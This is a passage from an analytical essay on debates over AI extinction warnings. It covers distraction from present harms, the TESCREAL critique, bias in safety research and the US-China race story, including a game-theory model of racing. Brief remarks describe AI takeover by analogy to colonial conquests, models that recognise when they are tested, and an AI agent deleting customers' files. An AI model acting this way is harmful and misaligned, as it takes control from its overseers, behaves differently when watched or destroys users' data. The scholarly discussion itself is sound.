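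Some of the same people suspect that the complaint comes up so often about AI because those giving the warnings are competing for standing. The people who complain about infections mostly also complain about waiting lists, so success with one complaint raises their credibility on the other. In AI, the two sets of warnings come from rival camps. If ministers decide that Eliezer Yudkowsky was right about extinction, they may take him more seriously on everything else and Gebru less. This is untested speculation about motives, but it would give critics a better explanation than a fixed supply of attention, since ministers who start inviting one camp may stop calling the other. It also fits the Free Press letter, which was about whom journalists choose to interview.

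In *Nature and the Machines* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price and Matthew Connelly, a historian who then directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, responded to Nature's editorial. They found it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. They also saw causal links between present harms and extinction risks. For instance, if addictive phone apps contribute to a mental health crisis, society will find every other threat harder to handle.

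Price and Connelly also argued that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is why emergency departments test many healthy people with mild chest pain to avoid sending home someone with a dangerous heart condition. As a crude standard for AI, they suggested commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights. *Nature*'s editors could not have shown that the risk of extinction was below that level. Price repeated the argument in a journal article, *Big bang, low bar*.

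This is a good answer to an editor who dismisses the risk altogether. It is a weaker answer to Richards and colleagues, who accepted some research on extinction and were arguing about priorities. The remark about worrying about two things also applies better to a person than to a committee with little time before the summer recess.

Some people took both present harms and future risks seriously. Alondra Nelson, who had left the Biden administration that February, shared a statement about AI harms that Gebru had also signed. According to VentureBeat, Nelson cited a policy group she belonged to, which held that present harms and uncertain future risks both "warrant urgent attention". On the safety side, Brauner and Chan (2023) argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that the danger of catastrophe was no reason to keep quiet about present harms.

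### Laws, grants and searches after the warnings

If the extinction warnings had pulled resources away from present harms, there should be signs of it in the months that followed. Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on an analysis by Grunewald, who works in AI governance and looked for such signs in late 2023. He examined five kinds of evidence and considered each weak by itself.

Policy provides the most informative evidence on whether the extinction warnings distracted from present harms. Joe Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, some months after the warnings, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models. Members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and transparency. The best evidence that the warnings did distract is the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November. Three of its four round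 tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness together. The organisers explained that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. That is reasonable for a summit, since countries can deal with a biased hiring tool at home, but the organisers were still choosing which problems deserved the presence of world leaders.

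Grants point the same way as the executive order. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, raising the yearly amount from about $330,000 to $550,000. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose from about $115,000 a year to about $440,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies said they would give more than $200 million to work on AI's current harms. Foundations take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have been under way before the warnings. The totals also do not show whether present harms received a shrinking share of a fast-growing budget.

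Grunewald also looked at Google searches, using a simple statistical model to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of interest in AI generally. For most topics he could not distinguish the effect from zero. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a typical fluctuation), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for copyright fell by the same amount. The model assumes that no hidden factor affects several of these searches at once, which he admitted is unrealistic. His Twitter follower counts are even less useful as a guide to policy. Well-known critics such as Whittaker and Bender gained followers at least as fast during the extinction coverage as before it, perhaps because journalists wanted someone to disagree with Hinton.

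Finally, he compared the dispute to environmentalism, where few people call climate change a distraction from overfishing or habitat loss. He decided that this proved little, because almost everyone who cares about those problems also believes in climate change, whereas many critics of AI do not believe in the extinction risk. He concluded that people would do better to argue about how large the risks are, since agreement on that would end the quarrel over distraction. Agreement would settle much of the quarrel, but two people who both put the risk of extinction at 5% could still disagree about whether a speech on the subject helps or hurts a campaign against biased software.

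### Three experiments on newspaper readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people and registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential threats from AI. A second read five about immediate risks, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines came from real articles, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times so that differences between groups would come from the content rather than the writing style.

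Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. There were three main measures:

- capability, or how likely AI is to cause or be capable of causing the outcome;
- likelihood, or how probable the outcome is within the next ten years;
- impact, or how significant it would be if it happened.

In Study 1, in February 2024, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans about capability only. They then suspected that the capability question mixed up probability and severity. In Study 2, in May, they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons about likelihood and impact separately. In Study 3, in June, they used all three measures with 4,800 new American participants. Participants in the first two studies each rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in Study 3 rated every statement.

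The extinction headlines worked as warnings. They raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. On a ten-point version of the question the rise was 0.31, but this result was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the large number of hypotheses they were testing. If the distraction hypothesis were true, the same headlines should have lowered people's ratings of immediate harms:

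| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

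A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large, and researchers usually require one below 0.05 to call a result significant. Six of the seven changes are increases, although only the one in Study 1 is significant. The exception, a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, is the largest change in the table and just misses the threshold, so a critic could fairly point to it. But it did not reappear in Study 3, which was larger and collected more ratings from each person. A rough calculation from the p-values suggests that Study 3 makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely on any of the ten-point scales. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which describes their results better than the flat denial in their title.

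They also found that people were already more worried about present harms. Participants in every group of Study 3 rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones and more within AI's capability, but rated the impact of the two as roughly equal. The equal impact ratings are odd if participants were really comparing the end of humanity with biased decisions, which suggests that such scales measure general unease more than a considered ranking. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

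### What ratings of concern leave out

The experiments are strong evidence against a simple psychological version of the distraction argument, in which fear of extinction makes people worry less about other harms. However, the main measures cannot show which risks people would prioritize if they could not address them all, because participants could rate every risk highly. A legislator might rate biased welfare software eight out of ten both before and after reading about extinction, yet still use her only free slot for a bill on extinction risk. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank risks and to sign a petition for responsible AI. These tasks are closer to a real choice, but they used only the ratings to test the distraction hypothesis.

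Participants read only five short texts once, whereas the critics were worried about months of coverage. By 2024, most people in the control group had probably already seen similar headlines. None of the measures covers what foundations fund, whom lobbyists meet or how parliaments use their time.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of AI hype, had once argued that extinction warnings distract from present harms. When Hoes and Gilardi's study came out, he said publicly that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished between distracting individuals, which the study had examined, and distracting the groups that lobby governments. He thought the argument was wrong about these groups too, because since Biden's executive order the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other's work without wanting to cooperate.

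Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) ran a different kind of experiment for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, testing which messages about AI risks made 1,063 people want to act. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners who take extinction seriously and want the public to demand regulation, so the result did not favour their cause. They suggest that existential risk ranked last because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and have nothing in their own lives to compare with an AI takeover.

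They support this with polls and search data. In surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. In various polls, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, but few seem to act on it. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the two statements of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were also very low until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

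These findings weaken the claim that extinction warnings drew public attention away from present harms, since the warnings never attracted that attention. The findings also give safety campaigners a practical reason to talk about present harms. This may not reassure critics much, because a campaigner who takes up a child's death because it tests well can drop it when something else tests better. Critics also care about more than jobs and children, and Trippenbach and colleagues think stories of AI bias may seem as remote to most people as stories of extinction.

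They also cite research showing that elites and institutions largely determine policy on issues that the public considers unimportant. If AI is such an issue, the warnings could shift government priorities without affecting public opinion, and surveys of ordinary readers would not detect that distraction.

### Ministers and funders

The evidence about institutions is much thinner, and some of it suggests that policymakers listened to the critics. Britain's House of Lords concluded that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The peers still thought that nobody could rule out a catastrophe. The critics' warnings about distraction may have helped to prevent it. If so, the lack of a visible effect would be partly due to the critics and would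 be weak evidence that they were wrong.

The same article raises an objection that neither the peers nor the pollsters addressed. It argues that when wealthy groups in the global North stress existential risk, they encourage more investment in a digital economy whose burdens fall on poorer countries. A study of British or American opinion would not detect this effect. But Swoboda and colleagues' point about ChatGPT applies here too, since investors had an obvious commercial reason to put money into AI.

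At the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, policymakers moved away from existential risk. Brookings welcomed this for the time being, arguing that limited resources should go to more urgent dangers. The change offers a rough test of whether talk of extinction had been holding back work on present harms. If it had, that work should have gained once the talk died down.

In the United States, Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, removing its provisions on bias and workers along with those on dangerous models. Trippenbach and colleagues describe the policy that followed as a push for faster development, backed by the technology lobby. One country under one president proves little, and the administration had many reasons for what it did. But it wanted less regulation of any kind, and it removed both sets of provisions together. That is closer to what safety researchers would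 expect than to the critics' prediction in 2023 that extinction warnings would distract from present harms.

Some of the organisations have also moved closer to their critics. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a joint letter with the youth group Encode Justice that proposed American laws against both current and future harms. Its Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 addresses the replacement of workers and the concentration of power in unaccountable institutions, which Whittaker had accused the doomsayers of ignoring. The institute still campaigns on the larger danger, and more than 134,000 people have signed its 2025 call for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

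*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, still describes the distraction argument as contested. It contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's result with the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can leave documented social and environmental harms in a "visibility gap". The review treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

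Public records could help show whether the warnings drew attention away from present harms. A researcher could compare committee timetables and research council grants from before and after the Bletchley summit to see which subjects received less time or money as existential risk received more. Finding a control case would be hard, because ChatGPT reached almost every country at about the same time as the warnings. There may be no parliament that experienced the AI boom without also hearing that AI could kill everyone.

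## The TESCREAL paper and the origins of existential-risk thinking

Critics of the extinction warnings have also asked where the fear came from. The best-known answer is "The TESCREAL Bundle", a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday by Timnit Gebru, who co-signed the 2023 reply to the pause letter, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres. They wanted to explain why so many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most intellectual tasks. They argue that seven overlapping movements made AGI a goal, and that these movements inherited aims and prejudices from twentieth-century eugenics. They trace the fear that AGI will kill everyone to the same source.

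### Seven movements

The acronym began as shorthand. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 conversation with Gebru, Torres recalls that the two of them kept having to list the affiliations of the same few people. Nick Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, helped to found longtermism and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Torres had been a longtermist for years too. A digest of the paper by Globaia describes the movements roughly as follows:

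| Movement | Central idea | Leading figures |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to go beyond human limits | Julian Huxley, later Bostrom |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon bring a break in history | Ray Kurzweil, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Cosmism | Posthuman minds should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI |
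| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | Yudkowsky, who founded the website LessWrong |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | William MacAskill, Toby Ord |
| Longtermism | Improving the long-run future is a key moral priority | Bostrom, MacAskill, Hilary Greaves |

The financial links are easier to check than the intellectual ones. The investor Peter Thiel helped fund Yudkowsky's institute, now MIRI, where Goertzel was once director of research. According to Vrye Weekblad (2024), Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg approached Thiel after the institute's 2010 conference and got money from him for DeepMind, which Elon Musk also funded. Gebru told Truthdig that Anthropic had received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruism. Most of that came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire whom a jury later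 convicted of fraud. In a later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, Torres writes that the movement has had great influence in Silicon Valley since about 2015.

Some of the people who most feared AGI, or moved in the same circles, funded the companies building it. Gebru and Torres see hope and fear of AGI as "two sides of the same coin", a phrase that Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025) quotes from their paper. Yudkowsky's history fits this view. According to the *New Statesman* (2025), he was ecstatic about superhuman intelligence when he was young, and only later admitted that it could be malign.

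### The eugenics charge

Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics by their methods. In the first, which began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, eugenicists tried to control who had children. California alone sterilised more than 20,000 people, according to Seen & Unseen. In the second, which began late in the twentieth century, genetic engineering and other technologies offered a way to improve people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres place transhumanism in this second wave.

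Julian Huxley connects transhumanism to eugenics. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, led the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, and told a symposium in 1962 that "our present civilization is becoming dysgenic", meaning that its genetic quality was falling. But he also helped to found the World Wildlife Fund, and that doesn't make wildlife conservation a eugenic project. Gebru and Torres need evidence about later transhumanists to show that Huxley's prejudices survived in the movement.

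The TESCREAL paper cites messages from 1996 on the Extropians' mailing list in which leading figures ranked races by intelligence. Nick Bostrom apologised in 2023 for a racist message he had sent to that list. His 2002 paper on existential risks lists "dysgenic pressures", the worry that less intelligent people have more children. That listing is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Bostrom went on to say that IQ scores had been rising and that genetic change was too slow to matter much. A eugenic idea was on the field's founding list of dangers, but the passage isn't evidence that anyone acted on it.

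The most telling evidence is a score called PELTIV, which the Centre for Effective Altruism tested as a measure of people's expected long-term value. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that candidates earned points only for an IQ above 120 and lost points for an IQ of 100. People working on poverty or climate scored low, and people working on AI scored highest. This is evidence about how a movement considered choosing its members and the subjects they worked on, and it matters whether or not the movement's ideas descend from Huxley's.

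Transhumanists reply that they want people to choose their own enhancements, whereas the old eugenicists relied on the state. Torres doubts that the choice would stay free in practice. The reply also addresses only coercion, not the habit of ranking people by intelligence, and PELTIV ranked people that way without coercing anyone.

Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on history. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, they argue that engineers can test a system with a specific application but cannot properly test one whose uses nobody has defined. A general assistant, unlike a bridge with a maximum load, may get a request that no tester thought of. They therefore recommend building narrow, well-defined systems. Yudkowsky could accept nearly all of this, and research on models that recognise when they are being tested strengthens the argument.

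### Whose catastrophe counts

Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, points out that Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk includes a failure to reach technological maturity or to spread beyond Earth. A future in which people live sustainably and fairly, but with little further technological progress, would therefore belong in the same category as a nuclear holocaust. The definition would exclude the destruction of a single people, as in the imperial famines that McInerney raised. Gebru and Torres quote Bostrom's remark that, on this scale, even a "giant massacre for man" could be a "small misstep for mankind". Bostrom was describing a point of view and did not mean that massacres are acceptable, but anyone who adopts the scale has to be willing to apply it to the Atlantic slave trade.

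Some Indigenous scholars and anthropologists measure catastrophe on a different scale. Kyle Whyte, a Potawatomi philosopher, has argued that Indigenous people in North America already live in what their ancestors would have considered a dystopia. The Brazilian scholars Déborah Danowski and Eduardo Viveiros de Castro write that for the native peoples of the Americas, the world ended five centuries ago. By one widely cited estimate, disease, war and enslavement had killed about nine in ten of them by 1600. A "world" here means a people's land, language, kinship and gods, so some of the people can survive its end.

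*The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, by Schuster and Woods, found that the field lacked a discussion of the word "existential", and these cases add to that discussion. When a world ends in Whyte's sense, there are survivors, and the heirs of those who caused it are often still rich, so people can ask who owes what to whom. Only extinction leaves nobody to owe or be owed anything. That may be a reason to put prevention first, but it also means that a field concerned only with extinction will contribute little to questions of repair.

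Colonial history also bears on whether AI takeover is plausible. In 2020 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo cited the conquests of Cortés and Pizarro as precedents for it, because small forces with better technology and local allies brought down large empires. These cases support step 4 of the standard argument, in which people fail to stop a more capable opponent. But citing the fall of the Aztecs as a model for an existential catastrophe is awkward for anyone who denies that it was itself an existential catastrophe.

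Syed Mustafa Ali, of the Open University, interprets talk of superintelligence and mind uploading as an expression of "White Crisis", his term for periods when white dominance meets growing resistance and white people feel under threat. Earlier scholars had compared such talk with Jewish and Christian prophecy but said almost nothing about race. One of Ali's examples of White Crisis is Lothrop Stoddard's *The Rising Tide of Color* (1920). On this reading, people who fear the end of the world fear the end of the racial order that European conquest created after 1492. As people of colour win recognition as human, Ali argues, transhumanists make "transhuman" the new top rank, which again leaves everyone else one step below. In *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology* (2024), Ali extends this work and urges scholars to treat AI risk as political theology with race at its core.

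Ali presents White Crisis as one cause among several, but even this modest claim is hard to test. Stoddard said openly what he feared, whereas MIRI's researchers say they fear that machines will kill everyone, so Ali has to infer another meaning from the whiteness of their community and from parallels with medieval prophecy. White Crisis also recurs so often in his account that almost any decade would fit. The fear isn't confined to the West, since China, India, Kenya and Nigeria joined in warning of catastrophic harm from AI when they signed the 2023 Bletchley declaration. The arms-race story, with its anti-Chinese rhetoric, seems to support his argument better.

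### From origins to bias

A belief's origins cannot show that it is false. If a eugenicist had been the first to warn about asbestos, asbestos would still cause cancer. Gebru and Torres's own talk of a secular apocalypse resembles the argument Karl Löwith and Eric Voegelin made in the mid-twentieth century, that modern ideas of progress were Christian hopes in secular form. Löwith and Voegelin had political and religious reasons for making that argument, but that is no reason to reject the TESCREAL paper. The fear of AI is also older than the movement, which Torres dates to the early 1990s. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control eventually, and Grba traces the idea of an "intelligence explosion" to Turing's wartime colleague Jack Good in the 1960s.

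A field's origin can bias its choice of subjects without making its results false. A foundation whose founder died of heart disease may pay for excellent cardiology and never fund a study of malaria. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) records the charge, close to Whittaker's, that alignment researchers are members of an elite who worry about extinction because any lesser harm from AI would probably reach other people first. If that is right, there should be gaps in what safety researchers study.

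*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) draws on Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican theorist who argued that Western thinkers treated the white bourgeois man as representative of all humans. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% of the papers to 6.4%, overtaking ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race and none named Black communities. Only 11% mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

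Some of this follows from Silva and Oduro's definitions. They told the models to classify social bias as ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a frontier-safety problem, so few papers on race could have ended up under safety. They acknowledge this and offer three measures that they say don't depend on the labels, but one of these, how often safety papers mention race, plainly does. The vocabulary of the papers is better evidence. Among 254 papers that focused on race, only 3 described the racial harm in terms of safety. Several of the others found that toxic-language filters, which are a safety measure, harmed speakers of African American English, so a safety engineer who never reads the ethics literature could miss a fault in her own product.

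The study also counts against a simple version of the bias argument, in which a fixation on doom shaped the field. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling AI, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, while 72% were about interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Some of that work may be aimed at catastrophe in the long run, and the sample leaves out preprints, workshops and company reports, where much safety research appears. Automated metrics are standard in machine learning, and 94% of the safety papers relied on them, which may explain the absence of people from these papers better than eugenics does.

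Company rules matter more than conference papers because they determine when a developer has to act. Silva and Oduro note that most companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. A company can have good reasons to treat a bioweapon differently from a biased loan, but in writing its framework it still decides, in Silva and Oduro's words, "whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias".

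### Does the bundle hold together?

The best published defence of the movements is Ozy Brennan's essay *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, in the magazine Asterisk. Brennan objects that Torres treats them as one ideology although their members disagree about almost everything that matters in practice. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths. Some effective altruists worry about AI but reject transhumanism, and some give a fifth of their income to buy malaria nets. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, and so is closer to Yudkowsky on policy than Andreessen is.

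Brennan does accept that the members share some assumptions, such as that AI will largely determine the future and that minds descended from ours should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who, Brennan suggests, would look much alike to a medieval peasant. Torres says nearly the same in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, which describes doomers and accelerationists as disagreeing within a shared worldview. Brennan and Torres therefore differ less about the facts than their tone suggests. But if the same worldview leads some people to demand a ban and others to demand full speed, it does more to explain why they all talk about superintelligence than why companies are racing to build it.

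Profit is a simpler explanation for the race to build AGI. The AI Now Institute points to an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defines AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. Torres grants that Microsoft and Google want money, but still considers the TESCREAL worldview the key to the race. The relative importance of the two motives has probably changed over time. In 2010 hardly any ordinary investor expected to profit from AGI, so DeepMind needed believers to fund it. Now companies have ample commercial reasons to continue, and would probably do so even if everyone in Silicon Valley gave up transhumanism.

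### Extinction without longtermism

Torres's moral objection is mainly to longtermism. Torres writes that, for longtermists, the worst thing about an AI apocalypse would be the trillions of people who were never born, and the deaths of eight billion living people would matter much less. In 2019, Greaves and MacAskill helped their critics by writing that people evaluating actions can often "simply ignore" effects in the first 100 or even 1,000 years. *Eigenism* (2026), a work of moral philosophy, objects that such reasoning sacrifices the relationships people have now for "a hypothetical headcount in the distant future".

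Brennan replies that the fear of AI doesn't depend on any of this. Most people who worry about AI expect powerful systems within decades and think the danger is substantial. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, the expected death toll is 80 million living people, about as many as died in the Second World War.

Brennan concludes too quickly that the real disagreement is about facts and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it." Toby Ord, a longtermist, puts the risk of extinction from climate change at one in a thousand, and he has put the existential risk from AI at about one in ten. Both numbers are largely judgements, and a person's judgement depends partly on which dangers they and their friends have spent years discussing. If the field's origins have biased it, the bias is likely to appear in estimates like these. The remedy would be for people from other backgrounds to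 make their own estimates and explain the differences.

Longtermism does make a difference when the probability of extinction is tiny. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected 8,000 deaths among people alive today, which is serious but comparable to many other problems. A longtermist who accepts Bostrom's figure of 10^58 possible future digital people would rank that same risk above almost everything else.

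Counting future people also affects which catastrophes seem worst. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. He argued that the last 1% makes the greater difference because their deaths would also rule out all future generations. Someone who counts only living people will disagree, since the first 99% is nearly eight billion lives. That person and a longtermist could reasonably support the same treaty on AI, but they would be more likely to disagree about a bunker for ten thousand survivors. The longtermist might consider it an excellent investment, while the other would be concerned about who gets a place.

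## The story of an AI race between the United States and China

People who tell the arms-race story name a rival country and often describe its culture, so critics do not have to infer a racial fear, as Ali did from the doom story. The story spread in the United States after 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Critics consider the story both racist and dangerous. Its defenders reply that China is a rival whatever anyone calls the contest, and that a country that slows down alone will lose.

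### "Yellow Techno-Peril"

Kerry McInerney, Drage's co-host on The Good Robot, made the case about racism in her 2024 article *Yellow Techno-Peril*, published in *Big Data & Society*. She tracked the arms-race story for the AI Now Institute in 2022 and 2023. She skimmed headlines from daily news alerts for phrases such as "AI arms race" and kept the relevant articles, mainly from American media. She read these alongside speeches and official documents, including the 2021 final report of a national security commission on AI led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

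McInerney argues that much of this material follows the political theorist Samuel Huntington's idea of a "clash of civilizations". Huntington predicted in 1993 that the main conflicts of the future would be cultural. Governments can bargain over trade or territory, but in his theory the question in a conflict between civilisations is "what are you?", and nobody can change the answer. If a rival's conduct comes from its civilisation, there is little point in negotiating with it. McInerney quotes a journalist who traced China's advantage in AI to Confucius and was struck by the "docility" with which Chinese citizens accept limits on their liberties. A US Air Force general defended American military AI by saying that "our society is a Judeo-Christian society, and we have a moral compass."

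The Yellow Peril is an old European and American fear of invasion or domination from Asia. People who hold it tend to treat anyone of Asian descent as an agent of a foreign power. In Detroit in 1982, at the height of American alarm about Japanese cars, two men blamed Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draftsman, for lost jobs and beat him to death. McInerney sees the same confusion in the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. *MIT Technology Review* found that 88% of the people charged under it were of Chinese heritage.

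The comparison with Japan is her best evidence. Japan in the 1980s was a democracy and an American ally, yet Americans wrote about its technology in much the same tone, so dislike of one-party rule cannot fully explain how they write about China. Economic rivalry may not be enough to explain both cases either, since West German carmakers were also competing with Detroit in those years and caused much less alarm.

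McInerney thinks earlier critics missed this because they studied how talk of an AI arms race affects international relations and AI safety. They asked whether the term "arms race" was accurate and whether using it made war or accidents more likely. In doing so, they treated the fear of China as a bad estimate that better information about Chinese laboratories could correct. But a fear that draws on a century of stories about Asian invasion would probably persist even with better information.

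Some of her readings are strained. She finds that the defence analyst Paul Scharre's comparison of military AI with biological arms races uncomfortably echoes social Darwinism, but he was using a standard biological term for runaway escalation. She also objects to a think-tank president's hope of waking America's "animal spirits", which is John Maynard Keynes's phrase for business confidence. She chose the texts by hand and counted nothing, so she can show that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

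*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, also found what it calls AI nationalism, the belief that American companies advance the country's values and interests by building AI. But a speaker at the hearings who warned against the "Chinese model" was objecting to state control of technology, as a Chinese dissident might. McInerney considers such criticism of the Communist Party's authoritarianism legitimate. She asks only that commentators explain Chinese policy by politics and economics and distinguish the Chinese people from their government, which advocates of an AI race could do without changing their position.

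### What safety researchers said about race talk

Two of the earlier critics she had in mind were Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was then executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, *Best Paper Award*). Their paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) distinguished the risks of a race from the risks of talking about one. A real race could lead developers to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely. Talk of a race carries risks even before one exists, so they looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. They thought the talk had some basis, since companies were already competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced its ambitions.

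An article published by CNAS (2019), a Washington security think tank, dismissed the idea of a robot uprising but still concluded that the perception of a race was more dangerous than falling behind, because that perception would push every country to deploy unsafe systems.

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had already put the worry into mathematics. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Their assumptions are simple:

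- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* is enmity. At 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

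Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, and all of them have chosen the same *s*. One team now cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to a rival, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now has a slightly more dangerous machine, which costs it ε/*n*. The teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens at *s* = μ/*en*. (If that comes to more than 1, everyone chooses complete safety.)

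Armstrong and colleagues worked out two more cases, one in which each team knows its own capability and one in which everybody knows everybody's. When μ is 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

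Less enmity between teams makes every case safer. Extra teams make every case in the table more dangerous, although they can help when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities also increases the danger. A team that knows it is weak takes more safety risks to stay competitive, and a leading team that knows a rival is close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead.

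This doesn't mean that governments should withhold information from one another. The teams in this model cannot make agreements, but real governments could, and they would need a lot of information to enforce them. Armstrong and colleagues admit that secrecy can hinder trust. The model also assumes that safety is only a competitive disadvantage, but a company whose AI agent deletes its customers' files will lose customers.

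The safety researchers treat enmity, *e*, as a given in their model, while McInerney's article is about where some of it comes from. A general who believes that his rivals lack a moral compass will put *e* close to 1. If McInerney is right that talk of an AI race revives old racial fears, then such talk raises the chance of disaster in the model even when it is accurate about Chinese technology. Her critique is therefore compatible with the safety researchers' critique, although she wrote hers to fill a gap in theirs.

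### How a story could start a race

A smaller game shows how belief in a race could produce one. Suppose two countries each decide whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are invented, and show how good each outcome is for the country making the choice:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both countries do best if both slow down. But a country that slows down alone gets nothing, so its choice depends on the chance, *p*, that its rival will slow down. Slowing gives it 4*p* on average. Racing gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing is therefore better only when *p* is above two thirds.

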